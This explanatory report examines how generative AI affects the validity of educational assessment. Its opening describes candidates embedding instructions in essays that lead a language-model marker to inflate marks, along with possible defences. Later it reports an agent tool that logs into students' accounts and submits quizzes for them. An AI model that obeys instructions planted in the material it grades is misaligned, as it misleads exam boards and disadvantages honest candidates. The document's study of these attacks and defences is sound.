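A language model may follow an instruction that a candidate has written into an answer, because the prompt contains both the answer and the marking instructions. Older scoring programs do not have this weakness, because they only measure features of the text.

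Karjus and colleagues added an instruction to each of 100 randomly selected essays by 9th-graders, then had GPT-4.1 mark them using a prompt with no protection against such instructions. Marks rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. Human markers gave an average of about 16 on this exam, so the average gain would raise a typical essay to about 22.

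An exam board has several defences, none of them complete:

- **Instructions to the marker.** The prompt can say that everything in the answer is material to mark and never a command. This costs almost nothing, but the model may still follow the candidate's instruction.
- **Screening.** Software can remove invisible text and flag passages that seem to address the marker. It can miss an unusual wording, and it may flag an innocent essay that discusses AI.
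- **A second marker.** A feature-based program cannot follow instructions, so a large gap between its mark and the language model's is a reason to check the essay. The two methods also disagree on honest work, which means that small gains would escape notice and some honest essays would need checking.
- **Human readers.** A person who reads the whole answer will probably notice a visible instruction. If people read only a sample, most manipulated answers could get through.

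Karjus and colleagues recommend rules in the prompt and human oversight, but they did not measure how much either would have reduced the 6.43 points. An exam board does not know how much protection its own defences give until it has tested them with deliberately altered answers.

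## What does a score mean when candidates can use the same models?

An exam board that protects its marking model from hidden instructions may still not know whose ability the marks measure. If a candidate wrote her answer with a similar model, the mark may accurately reflect the quality of the text but not her own ability. The size of the error depends on what she used the model for.

### From explaining a topic to completing a quiz

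Suppose the history applicant writes her Weimar essay at home. She could use a model in several ways, and they damage different inferences.

| What the model does | Inference that it damages |
|---|---|
| Explains the hyperinflation before she writes | None, if she writes the essay herself |
| Edits her finished essay | Extrapolation to her own writing, if the degree requires good prose |
| Drafts an essay that she corrects | Extrapolation, to an unknown degree |
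| Writes the whole essay | Extrapolation, entirely |
| Logs in and completes an online quiz for her | Extrapolation, and the decision about who needs extra teaching |

When a student uses AI as a tutor to explain a topic, whatever she remembers afterwards is her own knowledge. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested how much undergraduates at Middlebury College learned with AI. The students studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI, then took tests without it immediately afterwards and a week later. Students with access to AI did better on the tests. Their gain shrank over the week, fading among those who had let AI write for them but lasting among those who had used it as a tutor.

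Other trials have been less favourable. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils. Unguided access to AI greatly improved their scores on practice problems but lowered their scores on an exam they took without AI in the same session. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have misjudged who had learned more.

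Editing is harder to classify. If the rubric rewards only historical reasoning, correcting a second-language writer's phrasing removes construct-irrelevant variance and makes the score more accurate. On a test of written English, the same corrections would hide the ability the test is meant to measure. Even in the history essay, a model asked to "make this clearer" can also repair a muddled argument, and so do some of the reasoning being marked.

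An agent is a model that operates software by itself. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* warns that agents can open a quiz on a university's learning platform, choose the answers and submit them without further input from the student. In early 2026, a tool called Einstein offered to do coursework in this way. According to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*, students had to give it access to their accounts on Canvas, a widely used learning platform, so that it could collect lecture notes and submit assessments. When an agent takes a quiz, the score measures the agent's performance instead of the student's. The login times and numbers of attempts, which a lecturer might use to find students who are falling behind, also record the agent's activity.

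### Two students and one chatbot

AI help can also make scores less reliable for ranking students, even when everyone has the same help. Suppose a weaker student would score 50 on an essay and a stronger one 80 without AI, but 85 and 88 with the same chatbot. If each score also contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5, the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1. That is small compared with the 30-point gap without AI, but more than twice the 3-point gap with it.

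| | Weaker student | Stronger student | Chance that the weaker student scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 50 | 80 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Both use AI | 85 | 88 | 34% |
| Only the weaker student uses AI | 85 | 80 | 76% |

When both students use the chatbot, the weaker one scores higher in about one sitting in three. This happens because the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 3, while marking errors stay the same size.

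The effect on a whole class is just as large. If the chatbot shrinks every gap between students' true scores to a tenth of its size, the standard deviation of those scores falls from 15 to 1.5. With an error standard deviation of 5, reliability falls from 15² / (15² + 5²), or 0.90, to 1.5² / (1.5² + 5²), or 0.08. The university would need to average 100 such essays from each student to get back to 0.90.

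If only some students use AI, reliability can stay high, because a student who always uses the chatbot gains the same advantage every time. As with any steady influence on scores, examiners could not tell from the reliability coefficient that the ranking partly reflected who had used AI.

Real help may not shrink gaps this much, or at all. In *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*, two groups of graduate students on a statistics course each had access to AI in one of two midterm exams. Access was associated with higher scores only when students had prepared adequately. If this pattern held generally, AI would widen the gap between strong and weak students. The pattern seems less likely on tasks that a model can complete without the student's help.

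### What the 94% includes

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% in the 2025 survey. The polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time students in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank.

The 94% includes anyone who had ever used AI in any of the listed ways while preparing assessed work. Universities allow or even require some of these uses, so the figure is not a cheating rate. The most common uses were explaining concepts (61%), summarising an article (49%), suggesting research ideas (40%) and structuring thoughts (39%).

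Fewer students had used AI to write. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into their work, 17% had generated text and edited it with a digital tool, and 12% had included AI text directly. Students could choose more than one answer, so the share who had done at least one of these lies somewhere between 25% and 54%. The share who included AI text directly rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Students reported all this themselves, and some may have hidden uses they thought improper.

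An older American survey tried to measure misuse itself. In spring 2024, more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities answered questions designed to make it easier to answer honestly. At least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, according to Kapoor's interview with Igor Chirikov, the UC Berkeley researcher who led the study. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov says the survey already feels "from a past life" because the tools and students' habits have changed so much.

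### How well models do the coursework

By 2024, researchers had found that models performed well on many university assessments, and current models can do at least as well. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested several models on assignment questions from two courses, with each model answering every question ten times. In Python programming, the models scored close to full marks on easy, medium and hard questions. In game theory, they scored close to full marks on the easy questions. Older models did worse on the medium and hard ones, and scores improved steadily with newer models.

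A high score by a model alone is a bad sign for an unsupervised task, because students can submit the model's answer without contributing anything themselves. The score does not show how many students do this, so researchers have studied what happens to grades when universities change the format of an exam, or when a new tool appears while the format stays the same.

### A natural experiment in Norway

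Brattli, Utne and Lynch (2026), in *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI*, studied 1,066 grades from a compulsory course on organisation and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. From 2021 to 2024, students took a written exam at home and could use any materials, which in the later years included AI. In 2025, because of AI, the university moved the exam into a supervised hall and allowed no materials. The lead examiner, the learning outcomes and the general grading standards stayed the same. Such a comparison is called a natural experiment because a decision made outside the study changed the conditions.

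| Year | Exam | Grades | A | B or C | D or E | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | At home | 260 | 7% | 54% | 36% | 3% |
| 2022 | At home | 230 | 7% | 53% | 36% | 5% |
| 2023 | At home | 211 | 9% | 53% | 32% | 6% |
| 2024 | At home | 186 | 7% | 56% | 35% | 2% |
| 2025 | Supervised | 179 | 7% | 36% | 39% | 18% |

The failure rate rose from about 4% over the first four years to 18%. A chi-square test, which compares the observed grades with those expected if the exam format made no difference, shows that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Failures account for about 81% of the test statistic. Brattli and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that AI had been helping some weaker students to pass, and that several of them may have come to depend on it.

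Brattli and colleagues' own figures give little support for that explanation. Students took the exam at home in all four years, and the failure rate barely changed after ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. In 2021 and 2022, when students could have had little or no help from it, 19 of 490 failed (3.9%). In 2023 and 2024, 16 of 397 failed (4.0%). They highlight the fall from 6% in 2023 to 2% in 2024, when AI use was spreading among Norwegian students, but that is a fall from 12 students to four, which chance could explain, and the rate in 2021 was almost as low as in 2024.

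The study lacks a supervised exam from before ChatGPT. Call the failure rate on such an exam x%. The supervised exam in 2025 had a failure rate 14.4 points above that of the recent take-home exams. Without ChatGPT, the difference between the formats would have been x − 3.9 points. The part of the gap that arrived with AI is therefore

14.4 − (x − 3.9) = 18.3 − x

AI would account for almost the whole rise if x were 4, and for none of it if x were 18. Nobody knows x, but there are good reasons to think it would have been well above 4. The supervised exam took away books and notes as well as AI, and it added time pressure and nerves, as Brattli and colleagues acknowledge. The grading criteria also required examiners to fail any answer that presented no relevant theories from the syllabus, and students in the hall, unlike those at home, could not look up a theory they had forgotten.

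AI may still have played a part. If students had been learning less since 2022 because they relied on AI, their answers at home could have stayed as good while their unaided knowledge declined. The decline would have shown up only in the supervised exam. The data fit this explanation as well as they fit an effect of format alone.

Either way, the two exams measured different things, even though they had the same learning outcomes and similar questions. A pass on one was not equivalent to a pass on the other, so the university cannot compare the 2024 and 2025 grades as if they were on one scale.

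### A Brown University exam with a longer record

A case at Brown University in the United States provides some of the evidence missing from the Norwegian study. Roberto Serrano normally held supervised exams in his advanced course on welfare economics, but in spring 2026, after a mass shooting on campus, he let students take a closed-book midterm at home. Gioino (2026), in *Humanity has chosen to become idiots*, reports that the 86 students averaged 96, although earlier midterms had averaged 65 to 80 and this one was harder. Forty students scored 100. When the graders put the questions into ChatGPT, it produced a convoluted proof where a simple one was available, and dozens of students' answers used the same reasoning.

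Serrano then held the final under supervision. Only 59 students took it, and they averaged 48. No earlier final had averaged below 65, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI powered cheating on take home midterms* reports that only two of the 59 came within 10% of their midterm mark.

The earlier finals had also been supervised, so the format alone cannot explain an average of 48. Students may have learned less because they relied on AI during the term, or because they expected another exam at home. The aftermath of the shooting may also have affected them. Serrano had never set a take-home exam in this course before AI, so there is no earlier one to compare the midterm with. But the shared proof is direct evidence of AI use, which the Norwegian study does not have. It is strong evidence about the class and much weaker evidence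 about any one student. The midterm also could not rank the top students, because it gave 40 people the same mark.

### Half a million grades in Texas

In a study of a single course, something other than AI may have changed the grades that year. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He measured each course's exposure to AI by the share of writing and coding among its required tasks, using syllabuses published before ChatGPT. He then compared how grades changed after 2022 in more and less exposed courses. This comparison removes the effect of anything that raised grades equally across the university, such as a general trend towards more generous marking.

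The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30%, in the exposed courses. Better learning could explain the rise, but it should also improve results in supervised exams, so Chirikov compared courses by how much homework counted towards the grade. In courses where homework counted for more than the median share, the rise in A grades was 16 points larger than in the others, according to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades*. Exposure through oral presentations, where AI helps less, had no effect on grades.

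This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but Chirikov did not observe who used AI. Lecturers in homework-heavy writing courses may also have become more generous after 2022 for reasons unrelated to students' use of AI. Another large study, from Israel, estimated that AI raised grades by much less, 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100, in courses that relied on take-home work. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reports that this estimate is not statistically significant in the strictest analyses, which include only courses that kept the same type of assessment.

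The Texas and Norwegian results also differ in which students gained. In Texas, the share of A grades rose while the shares of C grades and of D and F grades did not change, so the students who gained seem to be mainly those who would otherwise have received a B. In Norway, the share of A grades was the same with and without AI, and the change was greatest at the pass mark. Examiners who reserve the top grade for the best few answers each year would produce this pattern whatever help the students had. Neither study supports the general rule that AI mostly benefits the weakest students.

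### Is skill with AI part of the construct?

So far, "misleading" has meant misleading about what students can do alone. Some educators think this is the wrong thing to measure. Getting Smart's *Schools Are Testing the Past* (2026) contrasts a state writing test, taken in a locked browser without notes, with the workplace, where a memo may start with research and a prompt and end with a person checking the facts. It concludes that a test can be "perfectly secure and still obsolete". In validity terms, if the construct is writing as people now do it at work, the locked test underrepresents it.

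Language models are usually compared to calculators. Once calculators were cheap, mathematics teachers could decide that a trigonometry exam didn't need to test long division, allow calculators in it, and test arithmetic separately without them. A history department could likewise decide to assess candidates' judgement but not their prose, and let a model write the sentences.

The comparison with calculators is limited because a calculator performs a step that the student has chosen, while a language model can choose the steps too. If a student puts the Weimar question straight into a chatbot, the model selects the evidence, weighs the causes and writes the conclusion, which are the skills the department wanted to assess. Calculators also give everyone the same correct answer to a sum, whereas a model's answer varies with the version and sometimes with the run, and can be fluent but false.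 The risk of a false answer partly supports including AI in the construct, since checking a plausible draft is a skill that calculator users never needed to the same extent.

But a department that wants to measure skill with AI needs tasks on which the model alone does badly and a skilled user does well. In the example of the two students, suppose the chatbot would score 85 if someone just pasted in the question. The weaker student then added nothing, and the stronger student added 3 points, which is less than the random error in one score, so the essay measures the chatbot rather than the students. The Python assignments would already be unsuitable, and the game theory questions are becoming so. Each new model can make more tasks unsuitable, so the department would have to try its questions on current models before every exam.

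Many educators would measure the two abilities separately. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends restricting AI in some tasks, to establish basic fluency, and requiring it in others, so that students learn to criticise and verify its output. According to Ansari, a secure task supports a claim about what a student can do unaided, while an open task supports a claim about the quality of work she produces with the available tools. Both claims can be worth making, but a single mark that averages the two results supports neither very well. Brattli and colleagues argue that the worst case is a course where students use AI without any mention of it in the grading criteria or on the certificate.

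Which claim matters more depends on who will use the score. Admissions staff for a history degree that ends in supervised exams need to know what applicants can do in one. An employer that will give every recruit a chatbot may care more about the open task, but would still need people who can tell when the chatbot is wrong.

### Better models for those who can pay

If the construct includes using AI, scores depend partly on access to it. Chirikov told Kapoor that he expects gaps in AI use to widen, because students from richer families can pay for stronger models with fewer usage limits. In the HEPI survey, 59% of students from better-off households had used AI to generate text that academic year, compared with 51% of those from households where the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. Stephenson and Armstrong could not explain the gap, given that ChatGPT has a free version. Only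 38% of students said their institution provided AI tools, up from 9% in 2024.

The game theory results suggest that a better model would help most on the hard questions that separate the top grades. Free and paid models may both get an easy assignment right, but the weaker model is more likely to fail on these questions. Suppose that, of two equally able students, one would score 88 with a paid model and the other 82 with a free one. With the same random error as before, the student with the paid model would score higher in about 80% of sittings. This is much like differential item functioning, except that the cause is the tool instead of the question. A university can remove the difference in tools by giving everyone the same model, but some students will still have had more practice with it.

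### Was the damage already done?

Some scholars argue that AI has exposed a problem more than it has caused one. Crawford, Fitzgerald and Taylor (2026), in *The Essay and Multiple-Choice Questionnaires Are Not Dead, But No Longer Enough*, note that universities had struggled for decades with essay mills, collusion and students who paid others to do their work. They add that an essay can reward fluency over understanding, and that a student can pick the correct option on a multiple-choice test without knowing it is correct. Villena goes further in *Verifiable judgment*, arguing that if a machine can produce so much assessed work, "the assessment was probably not measuring what we thought".

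A test can measure a student's ability even if a machine can do the same task. A supervised arithmetic test, for example, measures whether a child can add. In a comment on Villena's article, Paul Vincent Smith replies that for a long time, conditions allowed a marker to reasonably infer a student's ability from a submitted essay. Validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so those conditions were part of the case for interpreting essay scores as evidence of ability. The inference had support when skilled help was expensive and most students wrote their own essays. Cheap help removed much of that support, even though the essay question stayed the same.

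Crawford and colleagues' narrower claim is more convincing, because the older weaknesses were real and universities had tolerated them. The Norwegian exam may be an example. If a supervised exam in 2021 would have failed far more than 3% of students, then well before students had chatbots, the take-home exam was passing people who could not explain the course's theories without a book.

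## Can work written with AI be detected?

Unaided markers seldom recognise essays written by a chatbot, which makes it harder for universities to treat essays as evidence of what students can do. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading in the UK, under the names of 33 fictitious students. According to PLOS's *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*, markers missed 94% of the submissions, which on average earned higher grades than real students' work.

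Universities therefore look for other evidence, such as statistical features of the text, a record of how the student wrote it, an odd pattern of right and wrong answers, or what the student can say about the work afterwards.

### What a text classifier measures

Most detectors are text classifiers. Developers collect writing by people and by models, then train a program to tell the two apart. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two kinds. One uses features that an expert can inspect. The other, a small language model fine-tuned on the raw text, usually performs slightly better but cannot show why it flagged an essay.

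A common feature is perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words of the text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A text's perplexity would be 2 if the language model assigned every word a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it assigned every word 0.1. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but people also write predictable sentences, for example when they have a small vocabulary or follow the fixed form of a lab report.

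The classifier turns such features into a score and flags any text that scores above a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through. A low false-positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) is therefore not evidence that a detector works well if it hardly flags anything.

A plagiarism checker can show a lecturer the source that a student copied, but according to guidance from the University of Kentucky, an AI detector can give only an estimate. Hao describes a partial exception for tests with a few fixed questions. The testing company uses AI to generate perhaps 200 essays for each question, then checks candidates' essays for overlap with them. This can reveal AI text even when the candidate wrote part of the essay.

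### Watermarks and writing records

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer builds into a model's output. In a common design, the software divides the vocabulary into two lists before each word and makes the model slightly favour one of them. Someone who knows how the software made the lists can count the favoured words. An unmarked text of 200 words will include about 100 favoured ones if each word is equally likely to come from either list, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. A count of 140 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million such texts.

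A watermark is strong evidence that a model produced the words, but the lack of one doesn't show that a person wrote them, because many models don't add watermarks and even modest editing can weaken one.

Writing records show how a text was produced. People pause, write in bursts and go back to revise when they compose as they type, but do much less of this when they copy out a finished text. Hao cites studies in which keystroke patterns distinguished original writing from copied text. These records are most complete in a supervised test on the testing company's own software.

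Version histories leave more room for doubt when students write at home. Suppose the history of an essay on the Weimar Republic shows 1,400 words appearing at once. The student may have pasted in a chatbot's essay, or her own draft from another program. If the draft was her own, she can probably produce it. A version history showing three evenings of false starts would be good evidence in her favour, even if a text classifier flagged the essay as AI-written.

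Logs of behaviour in online exams are harder to interpret. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2025) grouped 52 students by how often they selected question text, right-clicked or left the exam page. A student using an AI browser extension might do these things, but so might a student who highlights sentences as a reading aid.

### One thousand scripts

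Suppose a university runs 1,000 scripts through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The chance that a flagged script is AI-written depends on how many of the 1,000 scripts AI wrote.

| | 20% AI-written | 5% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written scripts | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Other scripts | 800 | 950 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 16 | 19 |
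| Flags that are right | 160 of 176 (91%) | 40 of 59 (68%) |

In the second case, almost a third of the flagged students did nothing wrong, although the detector is the same. If s is the share of AI-written scripts that the detector catches, f the share of others that it wrongly flags, and p the share that are AI-written, then

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Nobody knows p, but it can be roughly estimated from the overall flag rate. Turnitin (2026), which sells a widely used detector, reports that its tool rated about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 as more than 80% AI-generated. If the tool made errors at the rates in the example, then 0.15 = 0.8p + 0.02(1 − p), and p would be about 17%. The real error rates may be different, and so may p at any one university.

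False flags also accumulate. If the errors were independent, a student who submits 30 honest essays during her degree would have a 45% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. The errors probably are not independent, because a detector that misclassifies a student's writing once is likely to do so again. A few students would then face repeated suspicion, while most would face none.

Human readers do worse by the same calculation. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to judge essays, about half of which the commercial detector GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers' judgements matched GPTZero's classification for 68% of the essays they suspected and 70% of those they thought a person had written. This implies they suspected about 72% of the essays classified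 as AI-written and 34% of the others. At those rates, if only 5% of essays were AI-written, about one in ten of their suspicions would be right.

### How accurate are current detectors?

The best commercial detectors now seem to flag far fewer than 2% of human texts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, and it wrongly flagged one. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, 0.11%, it would wrongly flag about one of the 950 honest scripts in the example.

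Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite abstracts, then ran 400 rewrites from each through the detector Pangram. It missed 6.5% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23. If a student might have used Muse-Glimmer, a clean result from Pangram would therefore be weak evidence that they wrote the work themselves.

Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on abstracts rewritten by each company's earlier models, then tested them on rewrites by its next model. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, the detectors caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new models. They caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught almost all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of human-written abstracts.

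Other tests give different results because they use different texts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts correctly. Finding no errors in 200 texts is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Student work can be harder to classify. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) evaluated 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of students' coursework, theses and code. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code, and were biased against the formulaic writing of science and engineering students. After editing, up to 88% of the AI-generated content escaped detection.

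A university needs to know a detector's error rates on writing like its students'. It can easily measure false positives by running the detector on essays written before ChatGPT was released, which it knows people wrote. To measure how often the detector misses AI-written text, it needs new samples from each new model.

### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair is now old. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were each flagged by at least one detector. Those that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity, which suggests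 that the detectors mistook limited vocabulary for a sign of machine writing.

Later studies have not found this bias in every detector. Hao, who works at ETS, cites two 2024 studies he co-wrote, in which carefully developed detectors showed no bias against non-native writers in a large writing test. In the admissions data, GPTZero flagged almost no essays written before ChatGPT's release, and Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

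Freely available detectors can still be very inaccurate. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT. The false-positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars and 100% for Log-rank. The study had no native writers for comparison, so these rates do not measure bias against non-native writers. Binoculars produced no false positives here, but it missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests.

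Park and colleagues also compared the original manuscripts with versions that human editors had corrected. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Correction raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The writers and the content were the same, so the detectors were responding partly to style.

### When a model did only part of the work

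The HEPI survey suggests that most students who use AI do not hand in an essay written entirely by a model. A yes-or-no label puts everything between unaided work and a fully AI-written essay into one of two groups.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a language model had lightly edited abstracts from those years, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These flags are correct if they are taken to mean that AI was used on the text, but not that AI wrote it.

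Suppose that, of 1,000 scripts, a model wrote 50 and lightly edited another 300, and students wrote the other 650 without help. A detector that flags 80% of the AI-written scripts, half of the edited ones and almost none of the unaided ones will flag about 190 scripts, of which 40 are AI-written and 150 are edited. If the university forbids all AI help, nearly every flag identifies a breach. If it allows students to use AI for corrections, only 40 of the 190 flags (21%) do. A very low false-positive rate on unaided writing does not prevent the detector from flagging these permitted edits.

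Some detectors instead report the percentage of words written by AI, but that is unreliable too. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan put 81 essays through Turnitin's detector. It flagged none of the wholly human essays, but the results suggest it may overstate minor use of AI and understate heavy use. Even an accurate percentage would not show who thought of the argument.

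### Unusual patterns of right and wrong answers

Multiple-choice answers contain no prose to analyse, but their pattern across a whole test may be odd. Item response theory predicts that a candidate will get most of the easy items right and miss mainly the hard ones. Person-fit statistics measure departures from this pattern. The simplest counts the pairs of items in which a candidate got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. The two invented sets of answers below run from the easiest item to the hardest.

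| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chatbot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The student and the chatbot each have five right answers and three wrong ones, so at most 5 × 3 = 15 pairs could be out of order. The share of those pairs that are out of order is 0.07 for the student and 0.47 for the chatbot.

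Florida State University reports that Ben Sorenson and Ken Hanson used a related method to identify ChatGPT's answers to chemistry exams with almost 100% accuracy, though they tested only an early version of ChatGPT. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. All three had clearly more unusual answer patterns than people did when their answers made up 5% of the data.

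At 25%, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant. One reason is that what counts as unusual depends on everyone's answers, including the chatbots'. Another is that the comparison group had shrunk from 380 people to 60, which made any difference harder to detect. A difference between groups also does not show how likely one person is to be wrongly accused. Strugatski and Alexandron warn that a learning disability can produce an unusual pattern too.

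Better models are harder to detect with this method, because a candidate with every answer right has no pairs out of order, and some students earn full marks honestly. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues from the same research group, added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and these newer models scored very high. The chatbots as a whole still did badly on some questions. For example, 78% of pupils but only 37% of chatbot runs got one question about gas volumes right.

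*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes a way to detect AI use from particular wrong answers. For each question with a picture, the teacher secretly picks one wrong option at random and alters the picture slightly so that an AI assistant will tend to choose it. With four options, a student who makes her own mistake has a one-in-three chance of matching the secret choice, provided the alteration does not mislead people too. The chance that six wrong answers all match is one in 729 (3⁶). In a class of 300 students who each made six mistakes, the teacher should expect 0.4 students to match on all six by chance. The method cannot identify students who used an assistant for only a few questions or checked its answers.

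### Enough for a conversation, or enough for a penalty?

A flag can be reliable enough to justify talking to a student but far too weak to justify failing one. At 5% prevalence, 19 of the 59 students flagged in the example are innocent. Those 19 would have a needless conversation if the university talked to everyone flagged, but they would lose their marks if it failed everyone flagged.

Further evidence can make a detector's flag more conclusive. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 2% of others, so an AI-written essay is 40 times as likely to be flagged. If 5% of essays are AI-written, the odds that AI wrote a given essay are 1 to 19 before a flag and 40 to 19 after it, which is a probability of 68%. If the essay also cites a book that does not exist, and this happens ten times as often in AI-written essays, the odds rise to 400 to 19, or 95%. This multiplication is valid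 only if the two signs are independent among AI-written essays and among the others. A second detector adds less because it probably responds to many of the same features of style, and it may also disagree with the first. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified 108 articles as human-written out of 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated.

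A lecturer can also gather evidence by talking to the student. She might ask the Weimar student why she gave reparations so little weight, where she found a quotation, and whether she has notes or an earlier draft. An honest student may answer poorly because she is nervous, is speaking a second language or wrote the essay weeks ago, and a student who studied the chatbot's essay may answer well. Drafts and sources, which the lecturer can check, are therefore better evidence than fluent answers. If a cited book does not exist, the university can penalise the false reference without proving who wrote the essay.

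Evidence about a whole class cannot show which students used AI. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the scores of the 59 students who finished Serrano's course at Brown. The correlation between midterm and final scores was 0.06, compared with about 0.4 to 0.7 predicted by explanations that did not involve cheating. Answers that were not the students' own could have lowered the correlation, but so could a final that tested substantially different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores cannot identify who used AI or by themselves justify a sanction against anyone. The scores could justify replacing the midterm or supervising the next one.

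Students can also lose marks because a reader suspects they used AI, even if nobody accuses them. In the admissions study, Isley and colleagues adjusted for essay quality and GPTZero's result, and still found that officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written. An applicant whose own writing sounded like a chatbot's could therefore be rated lower and never have a chance to reply.

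Students can at least contest a formal penalty. In July 2025, the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published summaries of four complaints by students whom universities had accused of misconduct with AI. It upheld three wholly or partly, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026). Four selected cases cannot show how often universities get such decisions wrong. But in one that HEPI describes, the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers, which it could have investigated before accusing anyone.

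## How can assessments be redesigned?

Detectors can rarely prove who wrote an essay at home. Universities can instead supervise the work, or accept that students will use AI and set tasks that still show something about what they can do. Each design leaves out part of what a course teaches, and most take more staff time than a take-home essay.

### Why instructions are not enough

Many universities began with rules, such as "traffic light" schemes in which a red label on an assignment forbids AI, amber allows some uses and green allows any. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call such rules discursive changes, meaning that they rely entirely on instructions students are free to ignore. Printing "no AI" above the history department's take-home Weimar question would be a discursive change. A structural change alters the task itself, so it works whether or not students follow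 instructions. The department would make a structural change if it had applicants write the essay in a supervised room.

Corbin and colleagues think the traffic light comparison creates an "enforcement illusion". Drivers who run a red light risk a fine or a collision, but students usually risk very little by ignoring a red label, because nobody can see what they do at home. Requiring students to declare their AI use has the same weakness, since a student willing to ignore the label can also make a false declaration.

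An unenforceable rule can make scores less valid than no rule. In the earlier example of two students and a chatbot, the weaker student outscored the stronger one in 76% of sittings when only the weaker one used AI. A ban that only honest students obey creates that situation. Newton and Draper (2025), in *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, call such bans "forbidden fruit" clauses. The university tells students at home to work under exam conditions but does nothing to create those conditions.

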